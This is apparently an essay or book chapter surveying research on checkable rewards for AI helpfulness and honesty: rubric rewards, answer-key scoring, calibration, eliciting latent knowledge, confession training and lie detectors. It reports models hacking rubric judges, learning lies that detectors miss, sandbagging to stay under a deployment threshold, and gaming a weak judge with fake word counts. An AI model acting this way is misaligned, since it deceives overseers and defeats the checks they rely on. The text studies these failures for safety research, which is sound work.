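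The thought experiment shows that a perfect predictor of approval can reward bad answers. Whether the result is lethal depends on the system's power and aims, much as the danger of Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant depended on what it could do.

For a better kind of approval, the program might predict the verdict the person would give after a week of reflection or after hearing from a critic. Both would expose a good deal of flattery. But each improvement makes the verdict harder to collect, so developers have less data for training and testing the predictor. Nobody can observe what a person would approve of with unlimited time and full information.

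### How much accuracy is enough

The most direct reply to the argument from incompleteness is that an approximate account of values may be good enough. In the social network example, suppose the designers include all four attributes but give diversity and well-being only half the weight they deserve. Optimizing this proxy produces 6.3 each for revenue and engagement, 3.2 each for diversity and well-being, and a true total of 19.0 out of a possible 20. Leaving out diversity and well-being produces only 14.1. In this example, then, getting the weights wrong lowers the true total much less than omitting attributes does. The result depends on the squared limit, under which raising an attribute uses more resources the higher it already is. Without that limit, a small error in the weights could send all the resources to one attribute.

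The doubtful participant in the dialogue suggests that developers could avoid omissions by giving an AI a trillion examples of happy situations, which might capture every aspect of happiness that matters even though nobody can define it. The other participant agrees that the AI would probably learn a concept close to the human one. But training might still produce a system that aims for high ratings rather than happiness, because the ratings decide which behavior gets reinforced. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example of a mover illustrates the same problem. A language model trained on human writing can probably tell that a mover should walk round a vase, but that doesn't ensure it would do so when a faster route earned more reward.

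A second reply is that people mostly agree in practice. Most requests to a chatbot raise no deep question about values, so light optimization on ordinary requests may be fairly safe. Heavy search is riskier because it turns up unusual answers that judges have never discussed. People can also agree on examples while meaning different things. Two people may agree that a picnic was happy, although one means the enjoyment at the time and the other means the memory of it. A system that optimizes one could neglect the other.

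People can also correct errors as they appear, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mathematics is encouraging on this point. Their loss theorem assumes that the proxy never changes. At the start of the social network example, a small increase in revenue uses a seventh as much of the limited resources as an equal increase in diversity, so rewarding revenue and engagement is sensible. At the best point, the two increases use equal amounts. Designers who check regularly can stop there and keep the true total at 20.

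This guarantee has its own conditions. The designers must be able to observe the level of every attribute and remain able to change the proxy. The system must change the world slowly relative to how often they check. It must also be efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted attribute only to raise a measured one. If it might destroy well-being for almost no gain in revenue, the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that if the system holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy makes each gain in score a real gain, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

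OpenAI corrected GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was obvious to many users. A system that slowly made people worse at judging arguments would be harder to catch, because it would weaken the judgement they need to notice the problem.

### Mistaken judges and changed judges

Specifications of human values and of mathematical problems are both incomplete, though those of values are much more so. Mathematicians leave conditions out of formal statements and find many of the omissions by review. Developers can do the same for chatbots, as Shi and colleagues did with unanswerable questions. But a conversation can raise new conditions at any time, while a theorem has a limited number.

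If influencing a judge only leads the judge to make a mistake, the domain differs from an exact one only in degree. When a persuasive explanation leads someone to accept a faulty program, the program is still faulty, and a later test can show it. Checking may take far more work than it does in mathematics, and the harm may happen before the check, but there is still a fact to discover that doesn't depend on the judge's reaction.

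The difference becomes one of kind when the system changes what the judge wants. Someone might ask a chatbot whether to take a demanding job or keep more time for their family. Either choice may shape what they come to care about, so that ten years later they would be glad of whichever advice they took. Their later approval wouldn't show which advice was better, and they asked in the first place because they had no settled preference. If good advice serves what a person wants, a more accurate checker can't resolve this, because the answer depends on which version of the person counts. Philosophers who think some lives are better regardless of what people want would say there is still a right answer, but they don't agree on a test for it.

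Most people who ask for something, such as a bug fix or a shorter letter, still want the same thing afterwards. But a system rewarded for users' later approval could learn to change their preferences even when they ask for something ordinary. Developers can reduce that incentive by having people who never talked to the system judge its answers. Those judges would be harder to influence, but they would also know less about what the user wanted.

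## Can helpfulness be made checkable?

A request with no single right answer usually has parts that are easy to test. For the shortened letter of complaint, a program can count the words, a language model can grade the letter against a list of points, and the developers can wait to see whether the customer gets a refund. Any of these results can serve as a reward, but they differ in how much of the person's aim they cover and how easily a model can earn the reward without helping.

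### Three rewards for one medical question

A constraint checker is a program that tests an output for features such as format, length or a required item. If each test returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the reward can be either the average of the results or their product, which is 1 only when every test passes. Averaging gives the model partial credit to learn from when it rarely passes every test. But if a letter is tested for the right length, the right date and an order number, one that lacks only the order number still earns two-thirds of the reward.

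A *rubric* is a written list of criteria against which a judge, usually a language model, grades an output. The usual reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where each w is a criterion's weight and each c is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. The sum is exact, but every c in it is a learned scorer's opinion.

An outcome reward measures what happens after the user acts on the answer, such as whether the refund arrived.

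Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example that shows what each kind of reward leaves out. A man weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer works out a total deficit of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends only about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. (These are the dataset's figures, not treatment advice.)

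A constraint checker could require an answer to include the numbers 780 and 150 and use at most 100 words. "The deficit is 780 mEq, so give 150 mEq every hour" would pass, although that is four times the recommended dose.

The rubric does better. The table applies it to an answer that calculates the deficit correctly and then recommends the full 780 mEq. Gunjal and colleagues used the table's weights in one version of their training.

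| Criterion | Weight | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the deficit | 1.0 | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | not met | not met |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit | 0.7 | not met | not met |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the reduced dose | 0.7 | not met | met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met | met |
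| Says the acidosis is severe and calls for caution | 0.3 | not met | met |
| Avoids the error of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | not met | not met |
| Reward | | 32% | 51% |

The lenient judge accepts two criteria when it finds only half of what they require. Either way, the overdose answer scores well below a good one. But the rubric has no item about the cause of the acidosis or retesting the blood after the dose. An answer could meet all seven criteria and still contain a false claim about another drug. A doctor who wanted to know the cause before naming a dose would lose points.

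As an outcome reward, the hospital could use the acidity of the patient's blood after four hours. A larger dose usually corrects it faster, so this measure would favor the overcorrection that the reference answer warns against. Survival is closer to what matters, but it depends heavily on the underlying illness and the rest of the treatment. If better advice raised survival from 80% to 82%, a trial would need roughly 6,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

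There is also a more basic obstacle, which is that GRPO compares several answers to the same question, but a patient can receive only one treatment. Developers could train a model to predict the outcomes of the other treatments, but that model would be another learned scorer. Follow-up data can also mislead, for instance if most of the patients who come back are still ill. Outcome rewards work best when a test is quick and easy to repeat. For example, a developer can run 16 versions of a bug fix on 16 copies of a program and see which stop the crash.

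### What a rubric adds to a plain score

Most recent work uses rubrics, because they cover more than a constraint checker does and return a score within seconds. Gunjal and colleagues had language models use reference answers to write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They then used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, sampling 16 answers per question and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model on the judge's plain rating from 1 to 10.

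The best rubric method beat the plain rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors. In that method, the judge reads the criteria and then gives one overall rating, instead of adding up points by a fixed formula. A single generic rubric for all questions did worse because it left out criteria specific to each question.

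A smaller experiment helps explain the gain. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, a model trained on the plain rating scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer, with no rubric, raised the score to 31.7%. A rubric written without a reference answer gave 32.0%, and one written from a reference answer gave 35.9%. Much of the improvement therefore came from telling the judge what a good answer looks like, whether through a reference answer or a list of criteria.

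HealthBench also uses rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the main comparison, so a model that learned to exploit that judge's weaknesses in training could have scored higher in the comparison for the same reason. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent test because it has an answer key. The relative gain there was up to 7%.

### Judge errors and missing criteria

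A rubric can fail because the judge misapplies a criterion or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed the experiments in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to distinguish these failures. Some of the strongest evidence against rubrics comes from this team, which includes Gunjal, one of the people who proposed them as rewards.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same criteria but played no part in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of the criteria in each field.

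They measured the training judge's error as the share of its newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb. The medical model trained with the weaker judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

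The judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They marked a criterion with several parts as met when the answer met only some of them, as the lenient judge did with the bicarbonate answer. They also credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the specific point.

A better judge did not fix the lists themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical model trained under GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel members judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, changed as follows:

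| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and less than 9% to criteria that check for errors or unwanted material. After training, the model met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the second kind than before. Its answers became longer and contained more false claims. Suppose each extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a listed criterion and a 20% chance of being wrong. On average, ten extra sentences would then meet one more criterion and add two errors, and a rubric that only checks whether listed items are present would score the longer answer higher.

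This is good evidence that quality can fall as a model meets more of the listed criteria. It doesn't show what happens when a model meets all of them, since the trained model still missed more than half. The overall ratings also came from a panel of language models, which the researchers had compared with human experts only on individual criteria. A panel biased against long answers might exaggerate the decline. But longer answers can't be the whole explanation, because false claims also increased.

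### How a judge's preference takes over

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which mistaken preferences a judge has, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added known ones in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a judge's score as the sum of true quality, a bias and random noise. Their training reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, a particular format or praise of the answer itself. They logged the ordinary score separately and used it as a stand-in for true quality.

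They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks, using Qwen3.5-27B as both judges. By the ordinary score, six of the eight combinations of task and bias led to overoptimization. The model trained to praise itself on HealthBench scored 36.1 there, compared with 47.4 for training without a planted bias and 42.8 before any training. The model trained to praise itself on the instruction-following tasks scored 23.7 on IFBench, which tests instructions a program can check, compared with 33.3 for training without the bias. Optimizing for a feature unrelated to the task therefore damaged behavior that an exact checker could measure.

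In the medical tasks, the model began exploiting the blessing bonus at about step 68 but the self-praise bonus only at about step 460. It began exploiting a bias sooner when the favored feature already tended to appear in good answers. Early in training, the model learns such a feature along with real improvements, and the feature is already common by the time it starts to replace those improvements. This pattern is tentative because there were only six cases, but it suggests that the most dangerous biases may be those that favor features common in good answers.

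### Attacking a rubric before training on it

Developers can look for a rubric's gaps in advance by asking a model to exploit it. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie et al., 2026) does this with tasks that require a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support. One task is to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials and give no such probability, so a helpful answer has to explain that the figure is not available. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant a lack of effect. An attacking model gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

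Eleven language models wrote rubrics for 150 such tasks. A Claude Opus model read each rubric and wrote an answer to exploit it. A smaller Claude model graded that answer and an honest one, and Opus checked the attack against a hidden record of what the evidence allowed. An attack succeeded if it broke the record's rules and scored at least as high as the honest answer. Attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubric. On 45 especially hard tasks, the range was 36% to 98%. No attack succeeded against rubrics written from the hidden record, so a good rubric was possible in these cases for a writer who already knew the trap.

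The exact rates deserve little weight. Changing only the model that made the final check, with the same rubrics, answers and scores, raised the success rate from 33% to 76%. The attacker also had instructions to exploit the rubric, so these rates don't predict how often ordinary training would find the same gaps.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks to repair the rubric. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, a separate judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric requires only that the answer name Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also requires the correct location.

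On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one step and 74.0% for the best rival method. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came mainly from better criteria. It also depended on having the attacker write out a defective answer, since accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker just described possible gaps.

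The repaired rubrics also worked well as rewards. When the researchers used them to train three small models on 2,000 user requests, the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including every measure that adjusted for length or style. This is some evidence that the gains did not come from the kind of padding that Mahmoud and colleagues found. But the experiment did not track whether quality peaked and then fell in longer training, and GPT-4.1 judged all the results. The repair process can also fix only those defects that its own judge recognizes.

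### Changing how training uses the rubric

Another approach keeps the same list of criteria but makes it harder to predict which ones will count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. They scored all 16 answers to a question against the same shortened list, so the scores stayed comparable. A model that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organized" then earns nothing for the summary on the many steps that drop that criterion.

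They trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much to run, grade answers to new questions. Without dropout, the largest model's medical score from Sonnet peaked at step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. Dropping about half the criteria slowed the decline:

| Largest model, scored by Sonnet | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
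|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the best score. In science, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have beaten the later results with dropout by about 10 points. Dropout mainly protects developers who can't tell when to stop.

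Random removal works less well when some criteria are near-duplicates. If three criteria reward the same habit and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%, and it improved the scores further in these experiments.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for when to stop training that is easier to obtain. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrank as the model learned the rubric's criteria, and it stopped shrinking close to the point where the panel's scores peaked. Training on the weak judge's score had provided no such signal.

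*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a similar gap, without using a judge in training. A frozen copy of the original model is given the rubric, and the model in training, which isn't given it, learns to match the copy's word-by-word probabilities. Across four models, scores rose by an average of 6.1 points in medicine and 4.9 in science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best answers were about half as long. The model had no judge to exploit, and its target was a fixed copy rather than a score it could keep raising. But the copy will follow a rubric even if it is incomplete, and the tests measured only how well answers met rubrics, so they can't show whether overall quality improved.

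### The case for rubrics

Defenders can fairly say that much of this evidence concerns weak judges and long training. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in most of the runs where scores fell, and replacing it with a stronger one cut the loss in overall quality by more than half. Rubrics also make judging easier, because it is easier to decide whether a medical answer names a dose than whether it is good. Gunjal and colleagues tested judges of various sizes on pairs of medical answers, after deliberately making one answer in each pair worse. Every judge picked the better answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest improved most.

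A written list also lets people find and fix a particular fault, as *Rubric Armor* does automatically. If a reward model has learned to favor long answers, people can't fix it by deleting a line. The experiments that found a decline did not train a model equally hard on plain ratings, so they give no reason to think that rubrics fail sooner. Under moderate pressure, rubrics did better. Developers can also keep exact checks for the parts that allow them, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which the combination beat either kind of reward alone.

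This is a good reason to use rubrics instead of plain ratings, but a weak reason to treat them like a proof kernel. A stronger judge makes fewer errors in applying a rubric's criteria, and repair adds missing criteria that some judge can recognize. Neither is a reason to expect the rubric to be complete, and heavy optimization is likely to find what it leaves out.

### Which parts become checkable

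A program can exactly check an answer's length and format, whether it includes an order number, whether its arithmetic is right, and whether a bug fix stops a particular crash. Developers can optimize hard for these features as long as something else protects the rest of the answer. The bicarbonate example shows that an answer can contain every required number and still be dangerous.

Rubrics make it easier to judge whether an answer covers the important facts, explains a recommendation and gives the warnings a specialist would expect. People can usually agree on these criteria once someone has written them down, but a judge still has to apply them and can make mistakes. Criteria for what an answer should leave out are harder to write, because an answer can be wrong or irrelevant in endless ways. Rubrics need far more of these criteria, and a broad one such as "contains no false claims" leaves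 the judge with much of the difficulty the rubric was meant to remove.

The hardest part to check is whether the answer suits the person who asked. A worried patient and a doctor might need different answers to the same question, and they may not say what they already know or how much detail they can use. Someone writing a rubric from the question alone can only guess at these needs. Outcomes reflect them better, but for advice about health, work or family, outcomes arrive late, depend on many other causes, and never show what would have happened with a different answer.

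## Can honesty be made checkable?

Honesty looks easier to check than helpfulness, because whether a museum opens next Monday doesn't depend on who is asking. But people use the word for at least four different things, and an answer can have some of them without the others. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about that museum:

| Notion of honesty | How an answer fails | What a checker needs besides the answer |
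|---|---|---|
| Truth | It says the museum will be open, but the museum will be closed | The facts |
| Calibrated confidence | It claims 90% certainty, but only 60% of the answers given with that certainty are right | The facts and a stated probability, for many answers |
| Sincerity | The chatbot has a notice of the closure in front of it and says the museum will be open | Evidence of what the chatbot believes |
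| Avoiding false impressions | It says that the museum opens at ten on Mondays, which is true, but not that next Monday is a holiday | The facts, and what the reader concludes |

A model's "belief" here means information that it holds internally and uses to produce its outputs, whether or not that resembles human belief. Checking truth and calibration requires only facts about the world and a record of what the model wrote. Checking sincerity also requires evidence about the model's internals, and checking for false impressions also requires evidence about what the reader came to believe.

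### Answer keys

The usual test of truth checks whether a short answer exactly matches an answer key, but the key may be incomplete. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a valid answer can fail an exact match because the key doesn't list it. For example, if the key says George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*, her real name, Mary Ann Evans, may be marked wrong. Some benchmarks use a language model to compare the answers instead, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a judge sometimes accepts a wrong answer. It also gives an example of an ambiguous question, in which a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Nobody could find the error from the question and answer alone.

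Better answer keys and clearer questions can fix many of these faults. Like mathematics, truth also meets the independence condition wherever someone can establish the facts.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

Even a perfect answer key does not reward a model for admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing always has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, as it did in Shi and colleagues' mathematics training.

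Language models will always be ignorant of some facts. Kalai and colleagues predict that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training. They asked an open model three times for Kalai's own birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the other gave partial credit.

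Their remedy is a penalty for wrong answers that matches a chosen confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, the average score from giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t).

This is positive when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2 at this point, but its formula gives 3.)

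| Chance that the answer is right | Average score with right-or-wrong grading | Average score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

"I don't know" scores 0 under both systems, so right-or-wrong grading favors a guess in every row. With the penalty, answering is worthwhile only above 75%.

Kalai and colleagues want each question to state a confidence threshold for answering. Someone preparing a pub quiz can tolerate more wrong answers than a pharmacist, so no single penalty for wrong answers suits both. Whatever the stated threshold, the best policy is to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds it. Testers can check whether a model follows this policy by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing the error rates.

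Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained models with a reward of this kind. A right answer earned 1, an admission of uncertainty earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −1, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions, with retrieved documents to help:

| Training reward | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
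| No extra training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right or wrong | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Right, uncertain or wrong | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Compared with right-or-wrong training, the new reward halved the share of wrong answers and lowered accuracy by about four points. But on a harder set of multi-step questions, which the model had to answer from memory, it attempted about 24% and got two-thirds of those wrong. Attempting a question raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong, so the model would have scored better by declining most of the questions it attempted. The scorer penalized these wrong answers, so the failure came from the model's imperfect grasp of its own limits, not from the scoring.

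### Rewarding an accurate probability

Declining to answer is a crude way to express doubt, and a stated probability says more. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula under which reporting one's actual probability gives the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score. The model states a probability q that its answer is right, and the penalty is (q − a)², where a is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the actual probability is p, the average penalty is

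p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model's choice of q affects only the term (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model loses points for either overstating or understating its confidence.

Without the square, the Brier score would reward overconfidence. Suppose the penalty were the distance between q and a, and an answer had a 70% chance of being right. The average penalty would be 0.30 for claiming certainty and 0.42 for honestly stating 70%. Under the Brier score, claiming certainty still has an average penalty of 0.30, but stating 70% lowers it to 0.21.

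If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by adding 1 point for a right answer. If the model honestly states its probability p of being right, its average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². The model does best by finding the answer most likely to be right and stating its actual probability. Some other proper scoring rules, such as the logarithmic rule, would fail here even with the added point. The logarithmic penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened. If an answer has an even chance of being right and the model says so, the average reward would be 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, worse than the 0 for the absurd answer.

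Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs beforehand, so the model often lacked evidence. To measure calibration error, they grouped answers with similar stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

| Training reward | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error |
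|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, plus Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question the model had trained on. On other datasets, right-or-wrong training made calibration worse, while the Brier term roughly halved the original error. The model's confidence there was still off by about 20 percentage points.

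A model can also have a low calibration error without helping anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time could state 62% confidence for every answer and have no calibration error. Its average Brier penalty would be 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.24. The trained model's penalty was 0.21, so it could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but only moderately well.

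A scoring rule rewards predictions of the answer key, which may differ from the truth. If the people who wrote the key accept a certain kind of myth 80% of the time, a model scores best by reporting 80% confidence in such a myth, even if it has strong evidence that the myth is false. When the key is right, a proper scoring rule encourages sincerity as well as calibration, because the model can do no better than report what it expects. But many questions have no reliable key, and on those a model can score well by matching people's mistakes.

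### What the model knows and what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this problem with an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. An AI system searches through complicated plans and predicts what a camera will show after each one. People then approve the plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. But a plan might swap the diamond for a fake that looks just as good on camera. The system needs information about the swap to predict the picture, so the developers want to train it to answer a simple question, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

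Training is limited to scenes that people understand well enough to label. Two very different ways of answering would fit those labels. A "direct translator" converts the system's internal information about the diamond into an answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video and answers with that.

The direct translator and the human simulator agree on every scene that people label correctly, so they score the same on those scenes in training. They disagree when the video would fool a person, and developers have no reliable labels for those scenes. If people mislabel some of them in the training data, training favors the simulator. For example, if the video fools people in 100 of 10,000 training scenes, the simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 9,900.

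Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so their counterexamples show only that a method could fail. They find it plausible that training would produce the direct translator, because the system already holds the information and translating it may be the most natural way to answer. But they want a reason to expect this, and the reasons proposed so far have been easy to defeat. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward answers that vary with the system's internal state, since a human simulator's answers would mostly not depend on it. A simulator could still earn the reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

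Friedl (2026) proves in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method that relies only on feedback about behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Such methods could still produce honest agents most of the time, and the theorem does not rule out a guarantee from methods that use more than behavior.

Some recent work tries to train models on information that a human simulator would lack. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest persona on examples from a model that knows which of two answers came from biased instructions. If a reviewer could have written the examples after seeing only the answers, the persona might learn to imitate that reviewer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model during training how good the oversight is, in the hope that it can later answer as it would for an ideal evaluator.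 Both methods still depend on how the model generalizes to cases that people cannot check.

### Rewarding confessions

A narrower aim is to make a model honest about its own conduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training in which the model first answers a request and then writes a separate report. The report lists the instructions the model should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainty. A reward model scores this "confession" for honesty alone, and that score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps the reward for its answer and gets more for admitting that it cheated.

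OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. The chance that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess averaged 4.4%. The share of violations that went unconfessed must be higher, because the 4.4% is out of all cases, including those with no violation. If the model broke its instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations.

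The method does not assume that the confession's judge is hard to fool. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task on which a model has a 10% chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a trick, so the trick has a higher expected reward for the answer. Denying the trick in the confession might also succeed half the time. But an honest confession can point to the trick in the code, which is easy to verify. If the judge accepts such confessions more than half the time, confessing honestly has a higher expected reward than lying.

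An experiment with a deliberately weak judge supports this reasoning. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at recognizing failures. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

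So in this case, optimizing against an inexact scorer increased honesty. The conditions were favorable because the judge could check a confession by counting the words in the sentence it identified. A judge watching the video of the fake diamond could not confirm a confession that way, and might be more convinced by a claim that all was well.

Later tests suggest that confessions can be accurate about what a model did but not about why. After Barak and colleagues trained a newer version, it was generally more likely to admit that bad behavior had made it fail an objective. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The model often admitted to submitting wrong answers without explaining that it was trying to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline.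 Still, a judge can verify a wrong answer from the transcript much more easily than a motive.

Confessions also reveal misbehavior without preventing it. A model can't report a mistake it hasn't detected, and OpenAI found that such mistakes explained almost all missed confessions. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer every question honestly and still not reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about.

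### Training with a lie detector

Developers can also look for insincerity inside the model. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained a simple statistical classifier to recognize deceptive answers from activity in a model's middle layer. Each of their 65,000 examples contained some facts, a question, one answer that agreed with the facts and one that contradicted them. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Because the model's instructions contain the facts, an answer that contradicts them is good evidence of insincerity.

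They simulated raters who preferred lies to the truth unless the detector exposed them. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, and these values determined the preferences used in training. If every lie had the same probability d of being caught, a lie would be worth 2(1 − d) − d = 2 − 3d on average, which exceeds the truth's value of 1 only when d is below one-third.

The models kept lying even when detection rates were much higher. With GRPO, more than 85% of answers were deceptive when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of the lies in the original data. The models had learned to write the kinds of lies the detector missed, so the original detection rate no longer applied to them. Likewise, a checker's original false-positive rate no longer applies once a model trains against the checker.

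Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of paired answers instead of the model's own attempts, gave the model less opportunity to discover such wording. The table shows three of Cundy and Gleave's trained models:

| Training method | Share of original lies that the detector caught | Share of answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
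| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Using a KL penalty to keep the model close to an honest starting point also helped. With a detector that caught about 70% of the original lies, a strong penalty reduced lying almost to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. With the weakest penalty, every answer followed one template that began with a notice about responding with caution.

Honest training therefore depended on an accurate detector, limited exploration or a strong tie to a model that was already honest. These conditions may be hard for developers to maintain, since limits on exploration and change can also hold back a model's abilities. Cundy and Gleave note that modern training for reasoning uses ever weaker KL penalties, which provide this tie. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters and are unsure what would happen with larger ones. Detectors work better on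 larger models, but a larger reward model would also need fewer examples to learn which lies go undetected.

Many of the deceptive answers still scored higher on the detector than truthful ones, although they fell below the threshold used in training. A stricter threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms. Developers can detect such evasion only if they have a way of measuring deception that isn't used in training.

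### Explanations with known reasons

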